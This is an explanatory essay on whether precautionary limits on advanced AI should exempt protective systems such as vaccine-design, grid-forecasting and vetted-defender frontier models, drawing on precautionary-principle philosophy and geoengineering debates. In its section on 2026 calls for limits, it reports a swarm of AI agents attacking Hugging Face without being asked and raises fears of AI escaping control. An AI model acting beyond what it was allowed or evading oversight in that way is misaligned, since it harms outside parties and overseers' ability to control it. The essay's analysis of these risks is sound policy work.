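# Should precautionary limits on advanced AI exempt systems that reduce other catastrophic risks?

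## What would it mean to exempt a protective AI system from a precautionary limit?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain of it. It comes from environmental and health policy, where it has shaped rules on marine pollution and genetically modified crops, and has been applied to AI more recently. A precautionary limit on AI restricts the building, training, release or use of AI systems because of a serious but uncertain danger, such as people losing control of very capable systems or attackers using them to build weapons.

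A protective AI system is one that people build or use to make a catastrophe from a source other than advanced AI, such as a pandemic or a long power failure, less likely or less harmful. A catastrophe here means many millions of deaths or the breakdown of essential systems across countries. A limit that blocks a protective system lowers the risk from advanced AI but may raise the risk of these other catastrophes. An exemption lets a defined system, use or user do what the limit would otherwise forbid.

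### The precautionary principle

Regulators often disregarded early signs of harm because nobody had proved a causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. This history is one of the main motives behind the precautionary principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In 1987, the countries around the North Sea adopted the first major international agreement to contain a version of the principle, which they used to regulate pollutants, according to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Discussions of the principle usually refer to three later wordings.

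The mildest version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Because this excludes only one justification for inaction, Turner and Hartzell observe that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, as long as they do not cite uncertainty as their reason.

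The Wingspread conference produced a stronger wording in January 1998. Its 32 participants, including scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, agreed that precautions should be taken when an activity threatens people's health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Their statement (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998) also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity, and requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

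The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reserves precaution for cases where someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, consistent with measures in comparable fields and open to review as the science develops. It must also rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and it should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group on this last point. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide this case by case and cannot demand it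 for all products.

These tests bear directly on exemptions. The European Commission requires "an overall advantage as regards reducing risks to an acceptable level", so a limit that slightly lowered the danger from AI but greatly raised the danger from pandemics would fail. The Commission wants regulators to consider less restrictive alternatives that achieve equivalent protection. It holds that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response and sometimes disproportionate. It also says regulators should not treat comparable situations differently, or treat different situations the same way without objective grounds. A single rule for a protein-design tool and a general-purpose AI agent would need such grounds.

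The Commission places the protection of health above economic considerations. That would settle the matter if a limit only reduced profits, but limiting a protective system could also harm health. Turner and Hartzell found the same difficulty in the dispute over genetically modified food, where one side feared long-term damage to the environment and the other pointed to hunger in poor countries. The Wingspread wording covers both human health and the environment but doesn't rank them for cases in which they conflict. The Commission offered its list as general guidance, with environmental and health risks in mind, and the list doesn't bind AI regulators.

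The philosopher Neil Manson, whose analysis Turner and Hartzell build on, found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a damage condition (how bad the possible harm is), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence is that the activity would cause it) and a remedy. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, combines them into a conditional. If the harm meets the first condition and the evidence meets the second, then decision-makers ought to take the recommended precaution. The knowledge condition is hard to set, because accepting any hint of danger as enough would cover every risky activity, while a high standard would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was invented to address.

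Someone who asks for an exemption can accept that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that the evidence justifies a limit, and still dispute how far the limit should extend. This disagreement about the remedy is narrower than the one between supporters and opponents of limits as such, and it leaves room for compromise because there are several kinds of remedy. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, preventing harm (making it less likely), mitigating it (making it smaller while the activity goes on) and repairing the damage afterwards. A developer could therefore be exempt from a rule of abstinence and still have to follow preventive rules on testing and security. Any request for an exemption starts from Turner and Hartzell's point that "even abstinence has a cost". For example, abstaining from AI might mean that a vaccine arrives too late.

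### Calls for limits on AI in 2026

Proposals to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. During 2026 the people who build the most capable systems also began discussing such limits.

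In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They worried that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work. By the time the blogger thezvi reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

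Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei conceded that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under the three-part rule, the incident is evidence of how present systems behave, but the size of the harm is still a forecast. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving outside evaluators a way to check, rather than halting training. Sam Altman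 of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By then, OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.) State lawmakers warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) that if researchers cannot keep models from going rogue, much of the digital infrastructure and many of the essential systems that society depends on are at risk. Several protective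 systems would defend such infrastructure, including power grids and hospital networks, so the two sides of the argument often want to protect the same things.

Supporting limits does not commit anyone to a view on exemptions. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, but he rejected a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He expects AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. His view rests on the belief that careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it, and that the safety standard Anthropic wants others to copy is still far too low. This disagreement matters much more for an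 exemption that covers the most capable models than for one that covers small, specialised tools.

### Limits on training, on release and on use

A protective system needs an exemption only if the limit would block the protection. Whether it does depends largely on the stage at which the limit applies.

A limit on training stops or slows the creation of a model. OpenAI's voluntary pause was one example, and a legal speed limit on self-improving AI would be another. A limit on release lets a developer build a model but restricts who may have it. The US government applied such limits in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials later found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to postpone its general release and offer it in tiers with restricted access (Fortune, 2026). A limit on use leaves the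 model available but forbids particular activities, such as letting an AI agent operate the controls of a power station.

Three cases show how much the stage matters.

Case A is a narrow model, meaning one that works in a single domain, and it helps scientists detect pathogens or design vaccines. Case B is a narrow system that forecasts load and faults on an electricity grid and helps engineers restore power after a failure. Case C is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its developer gives it only to vetted defenders of critical systems so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Restricting a model to vetted users is called managed access.

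| | Limit on training | Limit on release | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: pathogen detection and vaccine design | Blocks it if the rule covers biological models; a rule for general-purpose models alone does not | Blocks open publication, though the laboratory that built the model can go on working with it | Blocks it if the rule bars AI from work on pathogens |
| Case B: grid forecasting and restoration | Usually no effect, since the system need not be large or general | Little effect if the grid operator builds and runs its own system | Blocks it if the rule bars AI from controlling critical infrastructure |
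| Case C: frontier model for vetted defenders | Blocks any model not yet trained; no effect on existing ones | Blocks it unless the rule allows managed access | Blocks it if the rule bars the security work that defenders do |

The most prominent proposals of 2026 apply to frontier models, so cases A and B may not need an exemption from them. A rule that covers only general-purpose models above some level of capability already excludes a vaccine-design model. Lawmakers can achieve the same result with a well-drawn definition as with an exemption, and the definition is simpler because nobody has to apply for it. Exemptions become important for the narrow cases when a limit is broad, or when it covers a dangerous subject such as pathogens regardless of model size.

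Engineers may use a general frontier model to write a narrow system's software or produce its training data. A limit on frontier training would then slow case A or B even if narrow systems were exempt. Pacing mostly delays access to stronger models, so under Amodei's plan the defenders in case C would still receive one, but they would lose the protection it would have given in the meantime. If everyone follows the limit, attackers also have to wait for the stronger model, so the defenders need it less, but that need remains if only law-abiding companies comply.

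### Permission and requirement

An exemption allows people to build a protective system but doesn't require anyone to do so. If no company sees a market for a model that detects unfamiliar pathogens, nobody will use an exemption for case A and the risk of a pandemic will not change. A requirement would give a particular party, perhaps a grid operator or a government, a duty to build a protective system, pay for it or supply it to the people who need it. Someone can consistently support an exemption and oppose a requirement because they think the state should let people protect others without forcing them to.

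A requirement has to specify who must meet it, and the older texts give little help with this. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread statement uses the passive voice, so that precautionary measures "should be taken" without specifying who should take them or pay for them. Their revised version assigns the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity, but they admit that "contributes" is vague and that even failing to regulate might count. On that reading, a government that forbids a protective system contributes to the harm the system would have prevented.

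Who bears the burden of proof also depends on whether a government permits the system or requires it. Under the Wingspread rule, a developer who wants permission would have to show that the system is safe enough. When a government requires the system, the government is the proponent and should have to show this itself. Many ordinary policies fall between permitting a system and requiring it. The European Commission counts funding research among the possible precautionary responses, and a government could pay for case A or B this way without changing any limit or compelling anyone.

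Some people go further than any of the three cases and hold that nobody should delay superintelligent AI at all, because it would end most other risks, including disease and war. They may present this as a request for an exemption, but it would exempt the very system the limit exists to restrain, which would leave no limit. They therefore have to argue against the limit itself, by comparing all the risks of waiting with all the risks of going ahead. A legislator can grant cases A and B without taking a position on that argument. Case C is harder to separate from it, because the vetted defenders would use a frontier model, which somebody has to train first.

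## Can precaution guide a choice when both acting and refraining may end in catastrophe?

A regulator who exempts a protective AI system may help cause a catastrophe, but refusing the exemption may leave people exposed to a different one. Critics have argued since at least the early 2000s that precautionary reasoning fails in this situation. Its defenders have given several answers, which lead to different decisions about the vaccine model (case A), the grid system (case B) and the frontier model for vetted defenders (case C).

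### The argument that precaution defeats itself

The best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, objected in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that the precautionary principle offers no guidance because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction". In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he wrote that it "forbids the very steps that it requires". He was criticizing a strong version of the principle, under which the state must regulate whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment has at least minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He accepts weak versions such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

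Applied to a protective AI system, the argument has four premises:

1. A regulator must forbid any course of action that may cause a catastrophe, even if the evidence is incomplete.
2. Building the protective system may cause a catastrophe.
3. Withholding the system may cause a catastrophe.
4. Withholding the system is itself a course of action, so the rule applies to it as well.

The regulator must therefore forbid both building the system and withholding it. These are the only two options, so the regulator will break the rule either way.

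Sunstein supports the third premise by describing several ways a restriction can kill people. It can deprive them of a benefit, as when long testing keeps a useful drug off the market. It can push them towards a substitute with its own dangers, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. It can also make them poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. On some estimates of the link between wealth and health, spending that much could cause as many as 30 deaths. He stresses that researchers dispute those estimates, and at the high end, the weaker existing standard might have been causing more than 100 deaths a year. For protective AI, the loss of a benefit matters most of the three, and a limit that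 blocks case A would closely resemble a delay in approving a drug.

Manson reached a similar conclusion about a narrower rule, which he named the "catastrophe principle". Turner and Hartzell explain that this rule covers only catastrophic harm but requires no evidence beyond the bare possibility that an activity will cause such harm. Manson compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of Pascal reply that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution could lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the catastrophe principle also forbids every precaution it recommends.

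Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the strong principle useful even if it forbids everything. People notice risks they can easily picture, mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to trust nature more than new technology. The principle seems to give an answer because they notice only one of the dangers. After a swarm of AI agents has attacked a company, the danger from AI is easy to picture, but nobody can identify the people who would die for lack of a vaccine that scientists have not yet designed. In the year after a pandemic, people could instead focus on the danger of disease and overlook the danger from AI.

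Sunstein still proposes a narrower form of precaution, an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. It excludes the trivial risks that made the strong principle easy to defeat. But if building a system and withholding it both carry this kind of risk, the narrower principle applies to both, and a regulator still needs a way to choose between them.

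### Attempts to make the two dangers unequal

Many defenders of precaution think Sunstein attacked a principle that nobody holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that any risk at all triggers precaution and that the risks of regulating and not regulating are about equal. Most formulations of the principle require a serious harm, and in the historical cases that motivated it, such as asbestos, the harm from regulating was usually much smaller than the harm from waiting. This answers Sunstein well for asbestos but less well for protective AI, where supporters of an exemption claim that refusing it may also lead to millions of deaths.

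Another reply is to demand better evidence. The philosopher Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", and that a danger must first meet a minimal threshold of plausibility. This answers Manson, whose objection relied on bare possibilities. But Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a threshold helps only if one of the dangers falls below it. If the harm from the precaution also meets the threshold, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

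For protective AI, a lot depends on which claim has to meet the standard. There has to be evidence that the limit would make the difference, meaning that a dangerous pathogen appears, case A would have helped to stop it, and other tools fail, and not just that pandemics happen. Likewise, evidence that AI might escape human control has to concern the particular system being considered for exemption. A small grid-forecasting model has no obvious route to that kind of catastrophe, so a plausibility threshold may be all a regulator needs for case B.

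Some philosophers dispute the fourth premise instead. They argue that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Steel points out that this doesn't help a regulator, because passing a regulation is itself an act, and the stronger duty applies if the regulation causes harm. The distinction is more useful to a company that decides not to develop case A than to a state that forbids the company to develop it.

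Per Sandin, another philosopher, suggested that a precaution is always relative to a context. On this view, when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the relevant danger is infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this too, seeing no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm just because the decision-maker has framed the question narrowly. Like the surgeon, a commission told to consider only the dangers of AI would not have to consider harms outside its question, including the deaths of patients whom a vaccine model might have saved.

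### Steel's test of consistency

These replies don't solve the problem whenever both dangers are serious and plausible, so Steel changes the first premise. The principle has a different version for each way of specifying the harm, the evidence and the remedy, and he lets a regulator use a version only if it passes two tests. Consistency requires that the same version not also recommend against the remedy. Efficiency requires the regulator to choose the least costly remedy that passes the consistency test.

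Suppose a regulator adopts a version of the precautionary principle that bans any activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to kill many millions of people. The regulator uses this version to ban advanced AI, including biological models such as case A. Steel's first test applies the same version to the ban. If there is a scientifically plausible way for the ban to kill many millions of people, by leaving them without a vaccine, then the version also prohibits the ban, and the regulator can't use that version.

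The regulator can repair the rule in several ways. It can require a higher standard of evidence, one that the danger from AI meets and the danger from the ban does not. It can count only human extinction as the relevant harm, because losing a vaccine model is less likely to lead to that. Or it can narrow the remedy by exempting case A, so that the limit no longer blocks the vaccine and the objection disappears. On this account, an exemption may be what makes a limit justifiable, as long as the exempted model doesn't create a comparable danger, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. If it does, the regulator could add controls on who may use the model and run the test again.

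Steel's method limits how freely a regulator can adjust the rule to get a preferred result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have decision-makers first set a safety target, then define harm as missing that target, and then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule. But choosing the target is still a value judgement, and it can determine the outcome. A broad limit may pass without any exemption if the harm is extinction, but fail unless it exempts case A if the harm is many millions of deaths.

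Sometimes no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend either option, because the evidence is equally strong on both sides and no narrower remedy exists. Steel accepts this, writing that if no version could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion. A limit on AI that failed in the same way would need another justification, and so would a law requiring someone to build the protective system.

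### Worst cases, reversible and irreversible

When probabilities are unavailable, some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To apply it, people only need to rank the outcomes, without estimating how likely each one is or how much better one is than another.

Used without restrictions, maximin can be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the chance of getting 15 from the second is 99%. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

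- Decision-makers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance meets these conditions. The premium is a small, bearable loss, and without insurance a fire could ruin the household.

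An exemption for case C probably doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions. Suppose that the worst result of allowing the model is human extinction, and the worst result of refusing it is an attack that destroys essential systems and kills many millions, after which humanity recovers. Unrestricted maximin implies refusing the exemption, because humanity can recover from the attack but not from extinction. Gardiner's version gives no recommendation, because the minimum guaranteed by refusal is itself a disaster. People care a great deal about doing better than that minimum, so his second condition fails.

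Someone who still wants to refuse case C has to argue that extinction differs in kind from other catastrophes. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. If extinction is one of those outcomes and a recoverable catastrophe is not, the condition may hold. Martin Peterson once proposed a similar rule that removes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed level. Setting that level just above extinction removes case C and leaves refusal available, but setting it just above many millions of deaths removes both, and Sunstein's problem returns. Both rules depend on how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors, which is an ethical question that precaution alone can't answer.

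Irreversibility also can't settle the choice if both options risk irreversible harm. If Amodei is right that advanced AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, refusing case C might also end in extinction, because defenders would lack the model that could have stopped someone else's system. The worst outcomes of allowing and refusing it are then equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

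A rival rule, minimax regret, takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome any option would have given in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson's example, reported in the encyclopedia, has the same structure as the choice about a protective system. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5.

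| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 5 | 5 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst loss is 12 rather than 17. Minimax regret favours adding the iron, because its largest regret is 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary choice, while others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. For an exemption, the two rules conflict when the remedy causes moderate harm and the background danger is large, which may describe case A. They are more likely to agree on case C if only the frontier model could cause extinction, because the regret from allowing it would then be enormous.

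Steel also objects that Gardiner's four conditions describe an easy decision on which many rules agree, so they don't tell anyone how to proceed when a precaution is costly or dangerous. Gardiner's principle avoids contradicting itself, but Steel thinks it may do so by becoming trivial. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a less extreme approach, which gives worst cases extra weight without considering them exclusively. A regulator who followed it could accept a slightly worse worst case for the vaccine model in return for much better results in every other case, but would need some way to compare the size of the risks.

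### What the dispute over solar geoengineering adds

Climate researchers have argued for years about solar geoengineering, a remedy that might cause a disaster of its own. It would cool the planet by reflecting a small part of sunlight, for example with a thin layer of particles in the upper atmosphere or by brightening clouds. Judging by models, it could work quickly. But it would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would go on acidifying, and using it across the whole planet might disrupt the climate in ways that researchers can't discover through small experiments. Its supporters see it as a backstop in case countries don't cut emissions fast enough.

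Hartzell-Nichols (2012), in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management*, argues that no form of solar geoengineering that threatens catastrophe can be an appropriate precaution against the catastrophe threatened by climate change. She permits research only to find out whether some form would neither create new threats of catastrophe nor worsen existing ones. This lets a regulator avoid Sunstein's paralysis, because it rules out dangerous remedies as precautions, however serious the dangers they address.

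The obvious challenge is that a limit on AI is also a precaution, so it should face the same test. If blocking case A could lead to a catastrophic pandemic, the limit might be as inappropriate as a dangerous AI model. Hartzell-Nichols could reply that the limit neither creates nor increases the danger of a pandemic. This reply treats the world without the new system as the baseline. Nicholson (2022), in *Renewing the Precautionary Principle for the Development of Complex System Technologies*, defends a preference of this kind in the case of solar geoengineering, because some technologies add more uncertainty and threaten worse harm than doing without them. That may be true of a new frontier model, but it would be hard to argue for software that predicts demand on an electricity grid.

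Wieners, Hofbauer, de Vries and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* that the risks of researching, developing and perhaps using solar geoengineering have to be balanced against the climate risks it would reduce. In their view, rejecting the technology is not the natural default and needs as much scrutiny as pursuing it. They add that a future government could still use it in an emergency without understanding it well, and would then be more likely to make a bad decision.

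Gareth Davies and Julie Vinders (2025) make a legal case for this scrutiny of both sides in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*. They interpret the precautionary principle in EU environmental law mainly as a duty to be well informed. On this reading, an authority must survey the scientific knowledge about every available option, including doing nothing, before it decides. They call the case where both acting and refraining are dangerous the "symmetry problem" and see nothing in the law or logic of the principle that prevents its use there, though they admit that nobody has yet applied it to such a case.

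Davies and Vinders find that two reports for the European Commission failed this test. The expert report on solar geoengineering applied precaution to the dangers of the technology but not to the danger of facing extreme climate change without it. In their view, the experts confused the safety of a goal with the chance of reaching it. Low emissions would be safe, but a policy that relies entirely on reaching them is not safe if countries may fail. The second report, on ethics, supported a temporary halt to large experiments without considering that the delay might make the technology available too late. An AI commission would repeat the mistake if it assumed that health agencies would contain the next pandemic by ordinary means and then examined only the dangers of case A.

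This duty leaves a lot of discretion. European courts treat the choice of which risks to accept as political, and Davies and Vinders write that the principle "justifies caution but rarely compels it". But purely hypothetical fears can't support a restriction, and any restriction must still meet the Commission's requirements of proportionality and review. Permanently refusing to consider an exemption would fail the review requirement.

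In *Geoengineering*, a 2021 editorial in *Science*, environmental law professor Edward Parson describes rejecting an activity because of harms that might follow as "extreme precaution". He thinks this can be right when the activity risks serious harm that nobody can mitigate and the alternative is known to be acceptable. He rejects a ban on solar geoengineering research because the alternative to geoengineering is a future of uncertain and possibly severe climate change. Blocking research might not prevent later use, which could then be "less informed, cruder, and more dangerous". He would put the research in accountable public programmes, limit the scale of field experiments and reassess the programmes regularly.

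Opponents of such research mostly fear its political effects. The prospect of a technical solution might weaken efforts to cut emissions, and researchers might create momentum towards using what they develop. An exemption for case C raises similar worries because it would give companies a respectable reason to continue training frontier models. Davies and Vinders consider the fears about research legitimate if plausible, but want authorities to try less restrictive remedies first. They compare opposing the research on these grounds to opposing a lung cancer treatment because it might discourage people from quitting smoking. Wieners and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned about solar geoengineering became more willing to cut emissions, though other researchers dispute the results.

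Some of these scholars have an interest in the outcome. Wieners and colleagues declare that they work on solar geoengineering and could benefit from research funding, and Davies and Vinders received money from a project on responsible geoengineering research. Their arguments don't depend on trusting them, but caution about such interests also applies to AI developers who ask for exemptions.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Davies and Vinders note that scientists can test solar geoengineering on a scale too small to have significant wider effects. Research on cases A and B can often be contained in a similar way, with limited data and restricted access. Training a new frontier model for case C is different because the experiment produces the capability that people fear, and OpenAI's agents have already harmed another company. Parson's argument therefore supports studying existing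 models under controls much more strongly than training a more capable one.

### The burden of proof and the three cases

Sunstein thinks nobody could meet the burden of proof that the Wingspread statement places on an activity's proponents. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents have to prove safety only up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty. It also describes a proposal to share the burden, in which those who want a restriction provide some evidence of serious harm and those who want to go ahead provide information about the activity. Developers may prefer not to know whether their products are safe if the products count as safe until somebody proves otherwise, but having to demonstrate safety gives them a reason to investigate it.

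When a developer seeks an exemption, the developer proposes a system and the regulator proposes to forbid it, so the burden of proof could fall on either. Readings of precaution differ on who bears it, which explains many of the differences in the verdicts below. The verdicts apply each author's reasoning to AI and assume that the limit would otherwise block the system.

| Reading | Who has to show what | Case A: vaccine model | Case B: grid system | Case C: frontier model for defenders |
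|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong principle, as Sunstein describes it | Both sides have to show safety, and neither can | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Hartzell-Nichols | The developer: that the system threatens no catastrophe | Allow only if it could not help to create a catastrophic pathogen | Allow if its failure could not cause a catastrophic blackout | Refuse, except for research into whether a safe form exists |
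| Steel | The regulator: that the reason for the limit does not also condemn the limit | Exempt if refusal could cost millions of lives and access controls work | Exempt, because a narrower limit costs less | Depends on the safety target and on the evidence for each danger |
| Gardiner | Whoever relies on the worst case: that all four conditions hold | No answer if both worst cases are pandemics | No ground for refusal unless the system could cause a catastrophe | No answer, unless extinction outweighs every other loss |
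| Davies and Vinders | The regulator: that it has examined the risks of both choices | Open, but a ban is hard to defend if access controls would suffice | Exempt, unless the review finds a serious danger | Open, with regular review |
| Parson, on research | Whoever wants to block it: that doing without is acceptable | Allow research under supervision | Allow research under supervision | Allow research on existing models, with limits on scale |

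Case B causes the least disagreement. Unless the system can control the grid in a way that might bring it down, every reading except the strong principle either allows the system or gives no reason to forbid it. If the system has that kind of control, the regulator could restrict it to advising engineers, who would make the final decisions.

The disagreement over case A arises because a model that helps design vaccines might also help design a pathogen. Hartzell-Nichols would refuse the model while that threat remained, even if the model would probably save more lives than it endangered. Steel, and Davies and Vinders, would require the regulator to consider the people who might die without the model, and would prefer access controls to a complete ban. The choice between these positions depends partly on the factual question of how well such controls work, and partly on whether a regulator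 should treat the present level of pandemic risk as an acceptable baseline.

The readings differ most in case C, where it also matters whether the limit applies to training a model or to using one that already exists. If the model doesn't exist yet, an exemption means someone trains a more capable system, with the danger that involves. If it already exists, withholding it from defenders doesn't undo the training, so the remaining question is how much danger their access would add, for example if someone stole the model from them or used it to attack. A regulator who follows Hartzell-Nichols could therefore refuse an exemption for training but grant one for access to an existing model, provided that this access created no new threat of catastrophe.

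## Are protective systems merely permitted, or is there a duty to build them?

An exemption only lets people build a protective system. Some people think that if an AI system could prevent millions of deaths, somebody has a duty to build it. They argue that people who die in a preventable pandemic lose the same thing whether somebody released the virus or refused to stop it. Steel pointed out that regulations are acts of the state, and a limit on AI is a regulation. If the vaccine model (case A) would have saved those people and the limit blocked it, the state's act contributed to their deaths and the state has to answer for them.

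Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that the state should lift the limit. A duty to build protective systems requires a further claim, that the state or someone else must rescue people from dangers it did nothing to create. Many people accept some duty to rescue, but they usually think it is weaker than the duty not to harm, so it matters which duty a limit might breach.

### Does a limit do harm or allow it?

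James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly. Warren Quinn replied that killing can be much harder to justify than letting die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. Quinn's point matters more for a regulator, because the state has a reason for the limit, which is to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

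Imposing a limit is an act, but that doesn't settle whether it does harm or only allows it. If a benefactor phones her lawyer to cancel a regular payment and a child starves as a result, she has acted, but many philosophers would say she let the child die. Philippa Foot called removing a barrier that would have stopped a harmful process "enabling", and she counted it as a way of allowing harm. On her view, a state that blocks a vaccine model allows the pandemic to go on killing people.

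Others think that whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or allowing it depends on who provided the barrier. Jeff McMahan imagines a firefighter who puts a net under someone jumping from a burning building, and an enemy of the jumper who takes the net away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper, whereas someone who cancels their own gift to a starving village seems only to let the villagers die. McMahan therefore treats removing protection as allowing harm only if the person who removes it provided it, and if it either needed their continuing effort or had not yet begun to work. Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He considers this no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victims need don't belong to the person who withholds them.

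A government that cancels its own vaccine-model programme withdraws its own help, but if it forbids a company to run such a model, it blocks someone else's help, which is harder to justify on both McMahan's and Hanser's views. Their reasoning applies most clearly to a limit on use that shuts down a working system. It is less clear how it applies to a model that nobody has trained, since no protection exists yet to remove.

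The state may still have a good enough justification. Samuel Rickless thinks that a passer-by who moves the net from under one person to save five others merely lets the one die. A regulator who blocks case A to protect a larger number of people from AI is more like this passer-by than like the enemy. But the justification works only if the limit protects more people than it leaves exposed. Frances Kamm thinks a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards five others. If blocking a protective system counts as doing harm, a limit that merely replaced one catastrophe with another of the same size would be wrong for the same reason.

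The distinction between doing and allowing harm also counts against a duty to build. If the state exempts a company's system and the system causes a catastrophe, the company has done the harm and the state has allowed it. If the state built the system itself or ordered the company to build it, the state shares responsibility for doing the harm. A requirement therefore needs a stronger justification than an exemption for the same system.

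Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill think that anyone who relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm faces a kind of paralysis. Almost everything people do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, they should do as little as possible. Unforeseeable benefits may be just as likely, but Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good has no special moral significance to offset this (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour raises someone's risk as judged in advance. A regulator who accepts her reply can disregard accidents that nobody could predict, but still has to consider whether a limit would predictably leave people less protected than they would be without it.

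### Imposing risk without consent

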